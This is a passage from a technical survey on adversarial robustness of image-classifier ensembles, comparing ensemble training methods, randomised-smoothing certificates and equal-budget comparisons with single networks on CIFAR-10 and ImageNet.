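Deng and Mu also compared the ADP version with a single adversarially trained ResNet-18. The ensemble reached 46.3% accuracy under PGD and the single network 38.3%. They give the model sizes as "9M" and "43M", which appear to be megabytes. At four bytes per parameter, that would be about 2.2 million parameters for the ensemble and 11 million for the ResNet-18. The ensemble would be more robust at a fifth of the size, but the single network is a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 51.9% under PGD with the same number of steps, higher than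 the ensemble. Deng and Mu did not report AutoAttack results for the single network.

### Learning from the other members' disagreements

In *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), each member pays most attention to images on which the others disagree. With three members, these are the images where the third can decide the outcome. The method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), trains every member on perturbations that attack the average of all three. It also penalises each member for changing its prediction when an image is perturbed, and multiplies this penalty by

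exp( μ · |h_b − h_c| )

where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two members give the correct class. At μ = 5, the factor is 55 if these are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 if they are equal. A similar term for unaltered images protects standard accuracy.

CEAT appears much more robust than the earlier methods. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε of about 8/255, as measured in Deng and Mu's paper for eight ResNet-20s and in *Learning from Peers* for three:

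| Method | Eight members | Three members |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 9.1% | 39.1% |
| ADP | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 36.8% | 34.7% |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 44.3% |
| iGAT with ADP | 40.4% | – |
| CEAT | – | 51.8% |

The three-member ensembles all used adversarial training. The eight-member ADP ensemble probably did too, since ADP alone had no robustness left at a third of this budget. The number of members does not determine the ranking. The two TRS results differ by 30 points, which shows how much the details of training matter.

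Most of CEAT's advantage remains without its treatment of disagreement. A plain version, in which each member trains on perturbations against the whole ensemble, reached 56.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 59.3% for the full version and 51.4% for FASTEN, the best earlier method in the comparison. Weighting images by disagreement accounted for only 0.7 to 0.8 points. The plain version beat every diversity method in the comparison without any diversity penalty, although differences in the optimisers and training schedules may explain part of its lead.

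CEAT's three ResNet-20s have about 0.8 million parameters in total. The WideResNet-34-10 released by Mądry and colleagues has more than fifty times as many but reaches only 44.0% under AutoAttack. CEAT's 51.8% would therefore be impressive for such a small ensemble. However, Li, Guo and colleagues compare CEAT only with other ensembles, not with a single network of equal size, and report no attack designed for it. They found that raising μ improved accuracy under weaker attacks but slightly reduced it under stronger ones. Gradient masking could produce this pattern, so the result needs an adaptive evaluation.

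## Ensembles with certified predictions

New attacks can keep lowering an ensemble's measured robust accuracy, as they did with ADP, but not its certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction. It is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certifiable networks, points out that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy therefore excludes images with a certified but wrong label, such as a frog classified as a bird.

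### Randomised smoothing

Most certified ensembles use randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its usual form in 2019. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
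3. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the label's true share of the votes, which holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the certified radius R below. Otherwise, abstain.

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with 90% probability. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

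The certificate works because the noise clouds around two nearby images mostly overlap. If an adversary moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r, Φ⁻¹ of the label's vote share falls by at most r/σ. In the example, this value starts at 1.28, so r must reach 0.64 before it can fall to zero, where the vote share is one half.

Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.81σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. In tests in *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026), a single smoothed network's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 76% at σ = 0.25 to 42% at σ = 1. Like other recent work, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

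The certificate depends only on the vote shares, so it applies to any base classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. The base classifier can therefore be an ensemble.

### Why averaging steadies the vote

Consider a network's margin on each noisy copy, the score of the most common label minus the score of a rival label. Noise makes the margin vary, and the copy votes for the rival whenever the margin is negative. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, average the scores of k similar networks on each copy before it votes. The expected margin stays the same, but its variance is multiplied by

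(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between the variations of two networks.

Suppose there are two labels, the margin is normally distributed, and one network's average margin equals its standard deviation. The correct label then receives 84% of the votes, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.50. If ζ is 0.5, averaging three networks increases the radius to 0.61, and averaging ten increases it to 0.67. The radius stays below 0.71 however many networks are averaged, because the variance never falls below ζ times its original value. If the average margin favours the wrong label, averaging increases that label's share of the votes instead.

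Horváth and colleagues tested ensembles of ten ResNet-110s on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. Misclassified images count as zero in the table's average radius.

| Training method | Networks | Average radius | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 1 | 0.535 | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Noisy images | 10 | 0.648 | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
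| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

Consistency training penalises a network for changing its prediction between noisy copies of an input, and SmoothAdv is adversarial training for smoothed classifiers. Ensembling raised the average radius by 21% with plain noisy training, but by only 7% with consistency training and 3% with SmoothAdv, probably because networks trained with these stronger methods already had steadier votes. Three to five networks achieved most of the gain in every setting. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-50s with plain noisy training increased the average radius from 0.875 to 0.968 at σ = 1.

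One could instead use the extra computation to run a single network on more noisy copies. Horváth and colleagues compared the two options in a statistical model fitted to ResNet-20 outputs, starting from one network and 1,000 copies. Using 50 networks increased the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many copies increased it by 28%. More copies only make the estimate of the vote share more precise, whereas averaging networks changes the share itself. Extra copies matter most when the vote is almost unanimous, since 1,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 2.46σ. In tests with real networks at equal computation, the ensemble also did better, except at radii that its smaller number of copies could not certify.

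### Diverse gradients and large margins

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, give conditions for an averaging ensemble to be robust up to a radius r. Let m be the ensemble's margin at the unaltered image, using the correct label's confidence minus a rival's, and let G be the length of the margin's gradient. β limits how fast the gradient of each confidence can change. The ensemble is robust if every rival label satisfies

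G ≤ m/r − βr

and cannot be robust if some rival label has G > m/r + βr. Between these limits, the theorem leaves the answer open.

If two members each have a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1, with β = 0.2 and two labels, each member alone is robust up to a radius between 0.46 and 0.56. If their gradients are perpendicular, the average gradient has length 0.71, and the ensemble is robust up to at least 0.60, further than either member. If the gradients are parallel, averaging does not improve robustness. With β = 1, the theorem is no longer enough to show that the ensemble with perpendicular gradients is better.

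To be certifiably robust, an ensemble needs an average gradient that is small relative to its margin. Yang and colleagues describe diverse gradients and large margins as necessary and sufficient, but members with small, parallel gradients can also meet this condition. Diversity reduces the average gradient without making every member less responsive to its input.

Ordinary networks have a very large β, but averaging their confidences over Gaussian noise reduces it to at most 2/σ². Since a margin cannot exceed 1, the sufficient condition can still certify a radius of at most 0.71σ, whereas counting votes can certify up to 3.81σ. Yang and colleagues therefore get their certificates by smoothing the whole ensemble, as Horváth and colleagues do, and use the theorem to design a training method.

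Diversity-regularised training (DRT) looks at pairs of members that both classify a noisy image correctly. It penalises the length of the sum of their margin gradients and rewards large margins. Unlike GAL, which considers only the angle between gradients, this penalty also makes them shorter. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one ResNet-110 and for averages of three:

| Model | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
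|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, noisy images | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Three networks, noisy images | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Three networks, noisy images and DRT | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| One network, SmoothAdv | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Three networks, SmoothAdv | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Three networks, SmoothAdv and DRT | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

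Yang and colleagues say that ensembling without DRT usually adds less than two percentage points to certified accuracy, but it added about six at radii of 0.5 and 1.0 with noisy training. DRT helped most at larger radii. On ImageNet, it raised the noisy-trained ensemble's certified accuracy at radius 3 from 14.4% to 18.4% but lowered its standard accuracy from 58.2% to 52.2%.

These figures are low compared with the accuracy that the best adversarially trained networks keep under attack. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so a certificate for radius 1.75 covers all of them. The SmoothAdv ensemble with DRT achieved 24.1% certified accuracy at that radius, while the best single networks keep over 73% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Part of the difference arises because the ℓ2 ball also contains much larger changes to individual pixels.

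### Certifying several networks jointly

Smoothing certificates have a small probability of being wrong. Deterministic methods avoid this by calculating bounds on a network's outputs over the whole perturbation set. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* extends two such methods to ensembles. An average of several networks is a wider network with an extra linear layer, so a method that certifies single networks can certify the average too.

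The members in these tests were specialists, each trained for certified robustness on images of certain handwritten digits. The results are for MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1:

| Model | Certified accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
| Average of two specialists | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Average of five | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Average of ten | 85.6% | 1.5% |

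The specialist for the digit 3 had a certified accuracy of only 8.5% on its own. Certifying five specialists separately and requiring a majority to be robust left almost no images certified, because usually only one member specialises in the digit shown. Certifying the average as a whole avoids this problem.

Under a unanimity rule, the ten specialists reached 85.4%, but that figure counts an attack as failed if the ensemble rejects the altered image. The ensemble also rejected 9.7% of unaltered images under this rule. The networks had only five layers each, and the paper states that its methods do not yet scale beyond tiny models.

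### When combining lowers the certificate

Robust members do not guarantee a robust average. Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, bound an ensemble's certificate using its members' smoothness and confidences. If all members are equally smooth, the certified radius is proportional to the gap between the two highest confidences. Three labels and two equally weighted members are enough to show the possible outcomes:

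| Members' predictions | Confidences of member 1 | Confidences of member 2 | Members' gaps | Gap of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top label and runner-up | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Same top label, different runners-up | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Different top labels | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |

When all members choose the same top label, the average's certificate is never weaker than the weakest member's, but the average cannot correct the members' mistakes. The average's certificate can be stronger than the strongest member's only if the members have different runners-up. When members choose different top labels, the average may have no certificate at all.

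The possible gain shrinks as the members become more robust. With ten labels, an ensemble can reach at most 0.56 if its best member has a gap of 0.2, and at most 0.89 if that gap is 0.8.

Petrov and colleagues then tested Horváth and colleagues' own networks and found that ensembling slightly reduced robustness. For six ResNet-20s at σ = 0.25, the average gap on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images was 0.73 for the ensemble and 0.76 for one of its members. The ensemble did not beat its best member on any image, and it did worse than its weakest member on 3.9% of them. In one case at σ = 1, where the members were split between "horse" and "deer", each member had a gap of at least 0.09, but the ensemble's was 0.007.

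The two papers disagree because they combine the networks in a different order. Petrov and colleagues smoothed each network and then averaged the results, whereas Horváth and colleagues combined the networks on each noisy copy and then counted votes. Suppose three networks are each right on 80% of noisy copies and make their mistakes independently. Averaging their vote shares gives the correct label 80% of the vote and a certified radius of 0.42 at σ = 0.5. Taking a majority vote on each copy raises the share to 90% and the radius to 0.63.

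Combining first can still do harm, depending on how the networks' mistakes overlap. Three networks that are each right on 60% of noisy copies all have a certificate. But if exactly two of the three are wrong at once on 60% of the copies, the majority vote is right on only the other 40%. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) likewise warn in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* that averaging may hurt when the margins of different networks vary together as much as a single network's margin varies.

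A poor combination rule can also invalidate the certificate. A cascade returns the answer of the first member that can certify its own prediction. Suppose member 1 cannot certify its prediction for an image, but member 2 certifies "frog". On a slightly altered image, member 1 may certify "bird", which changes the cascade's answer even though member 2's certificate still holds. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that cascades' certificates are unsound for this reason.

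A two-member ensemble can sometimes be certified even if only one member is robust. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) mixes the two members' probabilities, with weight α on the robust one. The mixture is certifiably robust wherever the robust member's margin stays at least (1 − α)/α throughout the perturbation set. At α = 0.8, a margin of 0.25 is enough, whatever the fragile member predicts.

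### What the extra members cost

Certifying a smoothed ensemble requires every member to process every noisy copy. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Sadig and colleagues' single smoothed network took 33 seconds, while their three five-network ensembles took 162 to 171 seconds. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, the most accurate of these ensembles had a certified accuracy of 49%, compared with 37% for the single network.

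Horváth and colleagues reduced the computation in two ways. If the desired radius is known in advance, certification can start with 100 noisy copies and use more only while the result is uncertain. The ensemble can also skip its remaining members when the first few agree. Together, these shortcuts made certifying ten networks up to 67 times faster, which is quicker than certifying one network by the standard procedure. But sampling in stages also makes certifying a single network up to 34 times faster, so at these rates the ensemble still takes about five times as long.

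Combining certificates takes much less computation than combining networks. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several certification formulas to the same network's vote shares and keeps the largest radius. Nearly all the computation goes into estimating those shares, so the extra formulas add almost none.

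## One large network or several small ones at equal cost

Most of the ensembles described so far had several times as many parameters as the single networks they beat. Larger networks also gain from adversarial training, so an ensemble's advantage may come from its extra parameters rather than from combining separate models. To distinguish these explanations, we have to give the ensemble and the single network the same budget.

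### An ensemble is a wide network with missing connections

An average of k ReLU networks with p parameters each is a single network with about kp parameters, so every lower bound on the size of a robust network, including the exponential one, applies to the ensemble's total parameter count.

Under the law of robustness, ignoring constants, a network with p parameters that fits n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs has a Lipschitz constant of at least √(nd/p). For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, this bound is 12.4 with one million parameters and 6.2 with four million, whether the four million form one network or an average of four networks with a million each.

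Averaging four similar networks would not lower L to 6.2. If each network fits the noise by itself, each has an L of at least 12.4. The average of four gradients of length 12.4 has length 6.2 if they are at right angles to one another, but 12.4 if they are parallel. However, only the average has to fit the labels, so networks that are individually inaccurate can be less steep.

An ensemble also has a greater total width than a single network of the same size, but no connections between its members. Doubling the parameters of a single network makes it only 1.41 times as wide, while using two networks side by side doubles the total width. The extra width helps meet Kim and colleagues' bound on the first hidden layer, because the units of all members count together. At ρ = 0.5, the hardest dataset of CIFAR-10's size requires 768 units. Four members with 192 units each meet this requirement together,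 although none could robustly memorise the dataset alone.

### Training two networks as one

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared the two options directly on CIFAR-10. Their base model was a WideResNet with a width multiplier of 10. For the larger single network they raised the multiplier to 15, which makes it slightly more than twice as big. They trained pairs of base networks in two ways:

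- **Separately.** Each network trains against attacks on itself, and the two meet only at test time, when their probabilities are averaged.
- **Jointly.** The attack perturbs each training image to fool the average of the two networks, and both networks then adjust their weights to lower the loss of that average.

All the adversarially trained models used seven attack steps at ε = 8/255 and gave equal weight to unaltered and perturbed images. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and after 500 steps of two attacks, one that takes sign steps and a version of PGD that uses the Adam optimiser:

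| Model | Unaltered images | Sign steps | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 46% | 44% |
| One network of double size | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | – | 49% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained jointly | 87% | 55% | 52% |
| Two networks, no adversarial training | 95% | 13% | 2% |

Under PGD, the separately trained pair did no better than the double-size network. Joint training added five percentage points of accuracy at the same size, and the jointly trained pair was also the most accurate on unaltered images among the adversarially trained models in the table. The undefended pair in the last row still had 38% accuracy after 20 steps of the same PGD, so a short attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

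Joint training produces surprisingly poor members. Grefenstette and colleagues took apart an ensemble of four and attacked each network separately, using their strongest attack:

| Model | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Average of all four | 87.6% | 49.7% |

The fourth member misclassifies half of the unaltered images, yet the ensemble classifies almost 88% of them correctly. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that members may be more confident on the images where they are robust, so their correct answers carry more weight in the average.

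The loss function makes such specialisation likely. Suppose three members give the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.1. The average is 0.77, so the loss is only 0.26, whereas the fourth member's own loss would be 2.3. When the loss depends on the average probability, each member's share of the training signal is proportional to the probability it gives the correct label. The fourth member's share is about 3%, compared with 25% if each member had its own loss, so training does little to improve it on images that the others already classify correctly.

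A jointly trained ensemble is therefore more like one network with four branches than a committee of four classifiers, and its members are of little use separately. Choosing one of these four at random for each prediction would save three quarters of the computation but reduce accuracy on unaltered images to about 65%.

Going from two members to four improved accuracy very little. Under 20-step PGD, both ensembles had 52% accuracy at their best point in training, and at the end the larger one had 53% and the smaller one 52%. The larger one was also one or two points more accurate on unaltered images. The table's 49.7% for four members comes from a stronger attack than the 52% for two, so the two figures are not directly comparable. There was no single network of four times the size to compare with the four-member ensemble.

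### How far to trust the 2018 result

Grefenstette and colleagues tested their four-member ensemble carefully by the standards of the time. Converting scores to probabilities can flatten the gradient, so they attacked the members' raw scores and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. When they also averaged the scores instead of the probabilities, which removed this possible source of gradient masking, accuracy under attack fell only to 48.7%.

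The experiment predates AutoAttack by two years. When Croce and Hein retested published defences with it, accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points in eight cases. A drop that large is unlikely here, because every member of the ensemble was adversarially trained and the comparable network released by Mądry and colleagues lost only three points. But if the ensemble lost a few points and the single network did not, that would remove most of the ensemble's advantage.

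A later experiment by Zhang and colleagues at nearly equal size did not reproduce the benefit of joint training. They compared their margin-boosted ensemble with two larger models trained in one go: five ResNet-18s trained jointly, and a single ResNet-152, which is much deeper. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
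| One ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 82.1% | 51.0% |
| Five ResNet-18s, trained jointly | 55.9 | 82.6% | 51.7% |
| One ResNet-152 | 58.2 | 82.7% | 52.3% |
| Two ResNet-18s, boosted | 22.3 | 85.0% | 53.0% |
| Five ResNet-18s, boosted | 55.9 | 86.2% | 54.4% |

Five jointly trained networks were barely more robust than one, and slightly less robust than the ResNet-152. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues average raw scores instead of probabilities. Every member's scores then receive the same training signal, so the loss does not push the members to specialise. Grefenstette and colleagues also trained for far more passes through the data, about 1,280 (500,000 updates) compared with 100 here.

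The networks trained in sequence beat the larger single network, and two of them were enough. Part of their lead comes from Zhang and colleagues' new loss, which neither of the larger models used. But five networks trained by Abernethy and colleagues' method, which uses the ordinary cross-entropy, still beat the ResNet-152 by one point. Boosting also takes more computation, because the attack in each round has to run through all the networks trained so far. Five rounds require 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 network evaluations for each attack step on an image, compared with five for joint training. None of these ensembles has an AutoAttack result.

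Ensemble members can also differ in their training objectives. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) combined three separately trained robust networks by voting. Replacing one of three similar networks with a different kind improved robust accuracy under every attack tested, and using three different kinds improved it further. These ensembles have three times the parameters of one network, so the results show that variety helps, but not that an ensemble beats a single network with the same total number of parameters.

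### Equal budgets without an adversary

Theoretical results suggest that a single large model has higher ordinary accuracy than several small ones. Most of these results are for random-feature models, in which each unit of the fixed first layer is a feature and training only sets the weights on the features.

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) divides a fixed number of features equally among K models. All K models learn from the same data, with a ridge penalty on the squared size of their weights, and the ensemble averages their predictions. If the penalty is set to its best value for each K, the squared error on new data increases with K, so one large model is the best use of the features. The proof uses a standard approximation that becomes accurate for large models and datasets.

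Averaging K models divides the variance due to their random features by K, but each model is also smaller, and smaller models are less accurate and vary more. Ruben and colleagues show that if we adjust the penalty to keep the systematic error constant, enlarging a model reduces its variance faster than adding more models does.

The difference can be large when the models have far fewer features than there are training examples. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the exponents that Ruben and colleagues estimated imply the following effects of using ten times as many features:

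- Putting them all into larger models reduces the error by about 21%.
- Making the models √10 times larger and using √10 times as many of them reduces it by about 11%.
- Adding more models of the same size eventually brings no further improvement.

When each model has many more features than there are training examples, dividing the features among several models does little harm. The error then depends mainly on the total number of features, if the best penalty is small.

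Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reach a similar conclusion for models that fit their training data exactly, as large neural networks can. Without a ridge penalty, the average of infinitely many such models makes the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model. A finite ensemble is close to a single model with the same total number of parameters. In experiments with housing data, ensembles of small models differed substantially from a very large model, but the difference shrank once each member had more features than there were training examples. Ensembles of ordinary neural networks showed the same pattern, but less sharply.

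Grefenstette and colleagues' separately trained pair fits this theory well, since it matched the double-size network at 47% under PGD. The jointly trained pair does not fit, but joint training also violates the theory's assumptions by allowing the members to specialise. Ruben and colleagues assume that all members learn the same task from the same data, and they name specialised members as a case their theory does not cover.

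The measure of error is different too. Two functions that agree at every input have the same adversarial examples, so Dern and colleagues' exact result for infinite ensembles also applies to robust error. Their result for finite ensembles is weaker. Two models can make nearly the same prediction at a typical input and still differ at the worst point in that input's perturbation set, which alone determines robust error.

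Neither theory includes adversarial training, which has no obvious equivalent of the best ridge penalty. Robust overfitting suggests that adversarially trained networks are usually far from optimally regularised. In Ruben and colleagues' experiments, ensembles came close to the lowest error over a wider range of penalties than a single model did. An ensemble could therefore help in adversarial training by making up for poor regularisation, even if an optimally regularised single network would be better.

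### How much error averaging can remove

Training the same network many times, each time on a different random sample of the data, gives a range of predictions. The bias is the squared error of their average, and the variance measures how widely they spread around it. One network's expected squared error is the bias plus the variance. Averaging k independently trained networks divides the variance by k and leaves the bias unchanged. With a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, for example, the error falls from 0.60 for one network to 0.52 for five, and adding more networks cannot bring it below 0.50.

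Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, estimated the bias and variance of adversarially trained networks. They split the training set in half, trained a network on each half and compared their predictions. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the bias of a WideResNet-28-10 grew steadily as they raised the training ε from 0 to 20/255, and it was always the larger part of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the smallest ε at which the network misclassified more than 2% of the perturbed training images. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes of ImageNet.

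Averaging therefore has relatively little error to remove. The members of a typical ensemble also share a training set, so they vary less than networks trained on different data, and averaging them removes even less. Early stopping further reduces the potential gain, since it lowers the variance while slightly raising the bias.

Widening the network has a similar limit. Yu and colleagues found that, at ε = 8/255, increasing the width beyond a certain point reduced bias only marginally. Additional unlabelled images reduced both bias and variance, while starting from an adversarially pre-trained network mainly reduced bias. Yu and colleagues suggest that adding depth might reduce bias more than adding width. If so, a wider network, such as the one in Grefenstette and colleagues' comparison, is not the strongest single network to compare with an ensemble.

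Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis on perturbed images and again found that the variance was much smaller than the bias. This result is weaker evidence about ensembles than it seems, because in their calculation the adversary can choose a different perturbation for each network instead of one for all of them.

Voting can greatly improve robustness even when the networks' predictions vary little under attack. Suppose three networks have vulnerable sets that do not overlap. When each is attacked separately, all three may give the same wrong label with complete confidence. Their predictions then have no variance, so the whole error counts as bias, which averaging supposedly cannot remove. But any single allowed perturbation fools at most one of them, so their majority vote is still right. The stronger evidence against a large gain from voting is that separately trained networks have been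 found to share many of their vulnerable points.

### Three kinds of cost

Equal parameter counts do not mean equal training costs or equal costs per prediction. The table compares several ways of using k networks with one network of the same size as a member. It assumes the same number of training passes and attack steps throughout:

| Method | Stored parameters | Training cost | Cost per prediction |
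|---|---|---|---|
| Average of k networks | k | about k | k |
| Random choice among k networks | k | about k | 1 |
| One network k times as large | k | about k | about k |
| Average of one network's weights over time | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| One student trained on k teachers | 1 | k teachers plus the student | 1 |
| Mixture that uses one of k experts | up to k | about 1 | about 1 |

The average of k networks has one practical advantage over the large network: its members can run in parallel on separate machines. This shortens the wait for a prediction but does not reduce the total computation.

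**Weight averaging** keeps a running average of a network's weights during training and predicts with the average. If the weights change only slightly during the averaging period, the averaged network's output is close to the average of the outputs of the networks it combines, so it behaves roughly like an ensemble but needs only one network's computation. This does not work for networks trained from different starting points, because their hidden units generally come in a different order and averaging would mix units that detect unrelated patterns. Yu and colleagues list weight averaging among the changes behind the best adversarial training results of 2020. In Huang and colleagues' redesigned WideResNet, it added about one percentage point of robust accuracy.

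### Ensembles of pruned networks

Pruning can make the whole ensemble smaller than a single ordinary network. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, prune one adversarially trained network in twelve ways, combining four rules for deciding which weights matter with three parts of the training data. They then select a small group of the pruned networks that rarely fail on the same attacked images, and train the group together.

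With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each pruned network keeps about 5% of the weights, and the whole ensemble has a fifth of the original number:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 87.05% | 48.02% |
| Best single pruned network | 2.2 | 83.84% | 45.36% |
| Ensemble of pruned networks | 2.2 | 86.13% | 48.13% |

At equal size, the pruned ensemble is almost three points more robust than the best single pruned network. It takes less storage than the original network and runs 1.86 times as fast, but it does not take less computation to train, since it requires training the full network, twelve rounds of pruning and a final round of joint training. With a VGG-16, another convolutional design, the ensemble was one point less robust than the unpruned network.

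Combining pruned networks is not enough alone. Jung and Song add two penalties to the joint training, one against confident mistakes and one that keeps the networks sparse. Without these penalties, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 28.94%.

To save time, the ensemble runs its members one at a time and stops when the prediction seems reliable. This rule hardly affects robust accuracy with a fifth of the weights, but with half of the weights it raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.76% to 52.35%. A rule that only skips members should not make the ensemble harder to fool, and its abrupt decisions could be hiding gradients that the attack needs. The higher figure should therefore be checked with an attack designed for the stopping rule.

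### Distilling several networks into one

Distillation uses the ensemble only during training, when a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of larger teacher networks. In *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers*, Hamidi and Ye (2024) train three WideResNet-34-10 teachers on CIFAR-10 at the same time as a ResNet-18 student. Each teacher has about four times as many parameters as the student.

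Each teacher receives a different perturbed version of every image. The attack that produces these versions combines the usual step that increases the loss with a term that pushes the perturbations apart. On one test image, ten perturbations made this way were on average more than four times as far apart as ten made by PGD. The student receives the unaltered image and learns to match a weighted average of the teachers' scores, with more weight on teachers that have a higher loss.

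When Hamidi and Ye replaced the spread-out perturbations with ordinary PGD, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was between 48.3% and 50.5%, depending on how they combined the teachers. An earlier distillation method with the same combination rules and three teachers gave 52.2% to 52.6%. Hamidi and Ye report higher robustness for their full method, but every distillation method they compare uses three teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using more than one. A ResNet-18 trained on 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.5% with no teachers, which suggests better data may be a more effective use of the training budget.

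### Mixtures of experts

A sparse mixture of experts contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to one or a few of them. Adding experts increases the number of parameters while the computation per prediction stays roughly constant. The law of robustness depends on the number of parameters, not computation, so it leaves open whether such a mixture could be smoother than an ordinary network with the same running time.

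*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of linear experts with fixed routing can have a smaller Lipschitz constant than a single linear model. Suppose the data fall into E groups in perpendicular directions, and the router sends each group to its own expert. A single linear model has to combine all the experts' weight vectors into one. Because these vectors are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up, so if they are equally long, the single model's Lipschitz constant is √E times that of each expert. With 16 experts, the mixture's constant is a quarter of the single model's.

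The advantage depends on the data. If one group is the mirror image of the other but has the same labels, the best single linear model ignores the input and has a Lipschitz constant of zero, while each of the two experts has a positive constant.

The router is another possible weakness. When it chooses only the top expert, a tiny change to the input can switch experts and make the output jump. Puigcerver and colleagues therefore analyse a smooth version that weights the experts by the router's probabilities. Where two experts have equal weight, the router adds a slope of

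¼ · |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

Here f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the router's weight vectors for them. If the outputs differ by 2 and the weight vectors by 10, this slope is 5. The slope is zero if the experts' outputs are equal.

On ImageNet, Puigcerver and colleagues found that mixtures of experts were more robust than ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation, both with and without adversarial training. Attacks often changed which experts an image went to, but this did not make the mixtures less robust than the ordinary networks, apparently because different experts had learned much the same thing. The mixtures had more parameters, so the result does not show that they are more robust than ordinary networks of equal size.

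The evidence from convolutional networks is less favourable. *Robust Experts* (2025) cites earlier work that built mixtures from individual filters. These had more capacity than ordinary networks but behaved similarly under adversarial training.

### Pairing an accurate model with a robust one

An ensemble of a robust model and a more accurate but less robust one can also recover some of the accuracy on clean inputs that adversarial training loses. If the two models are weighted equally, an attack that makes the accurate model confidently wrong also makes the averaged prediction wrong, so the robust model needs more weight or the accurate model needs to be somewhat robust too.

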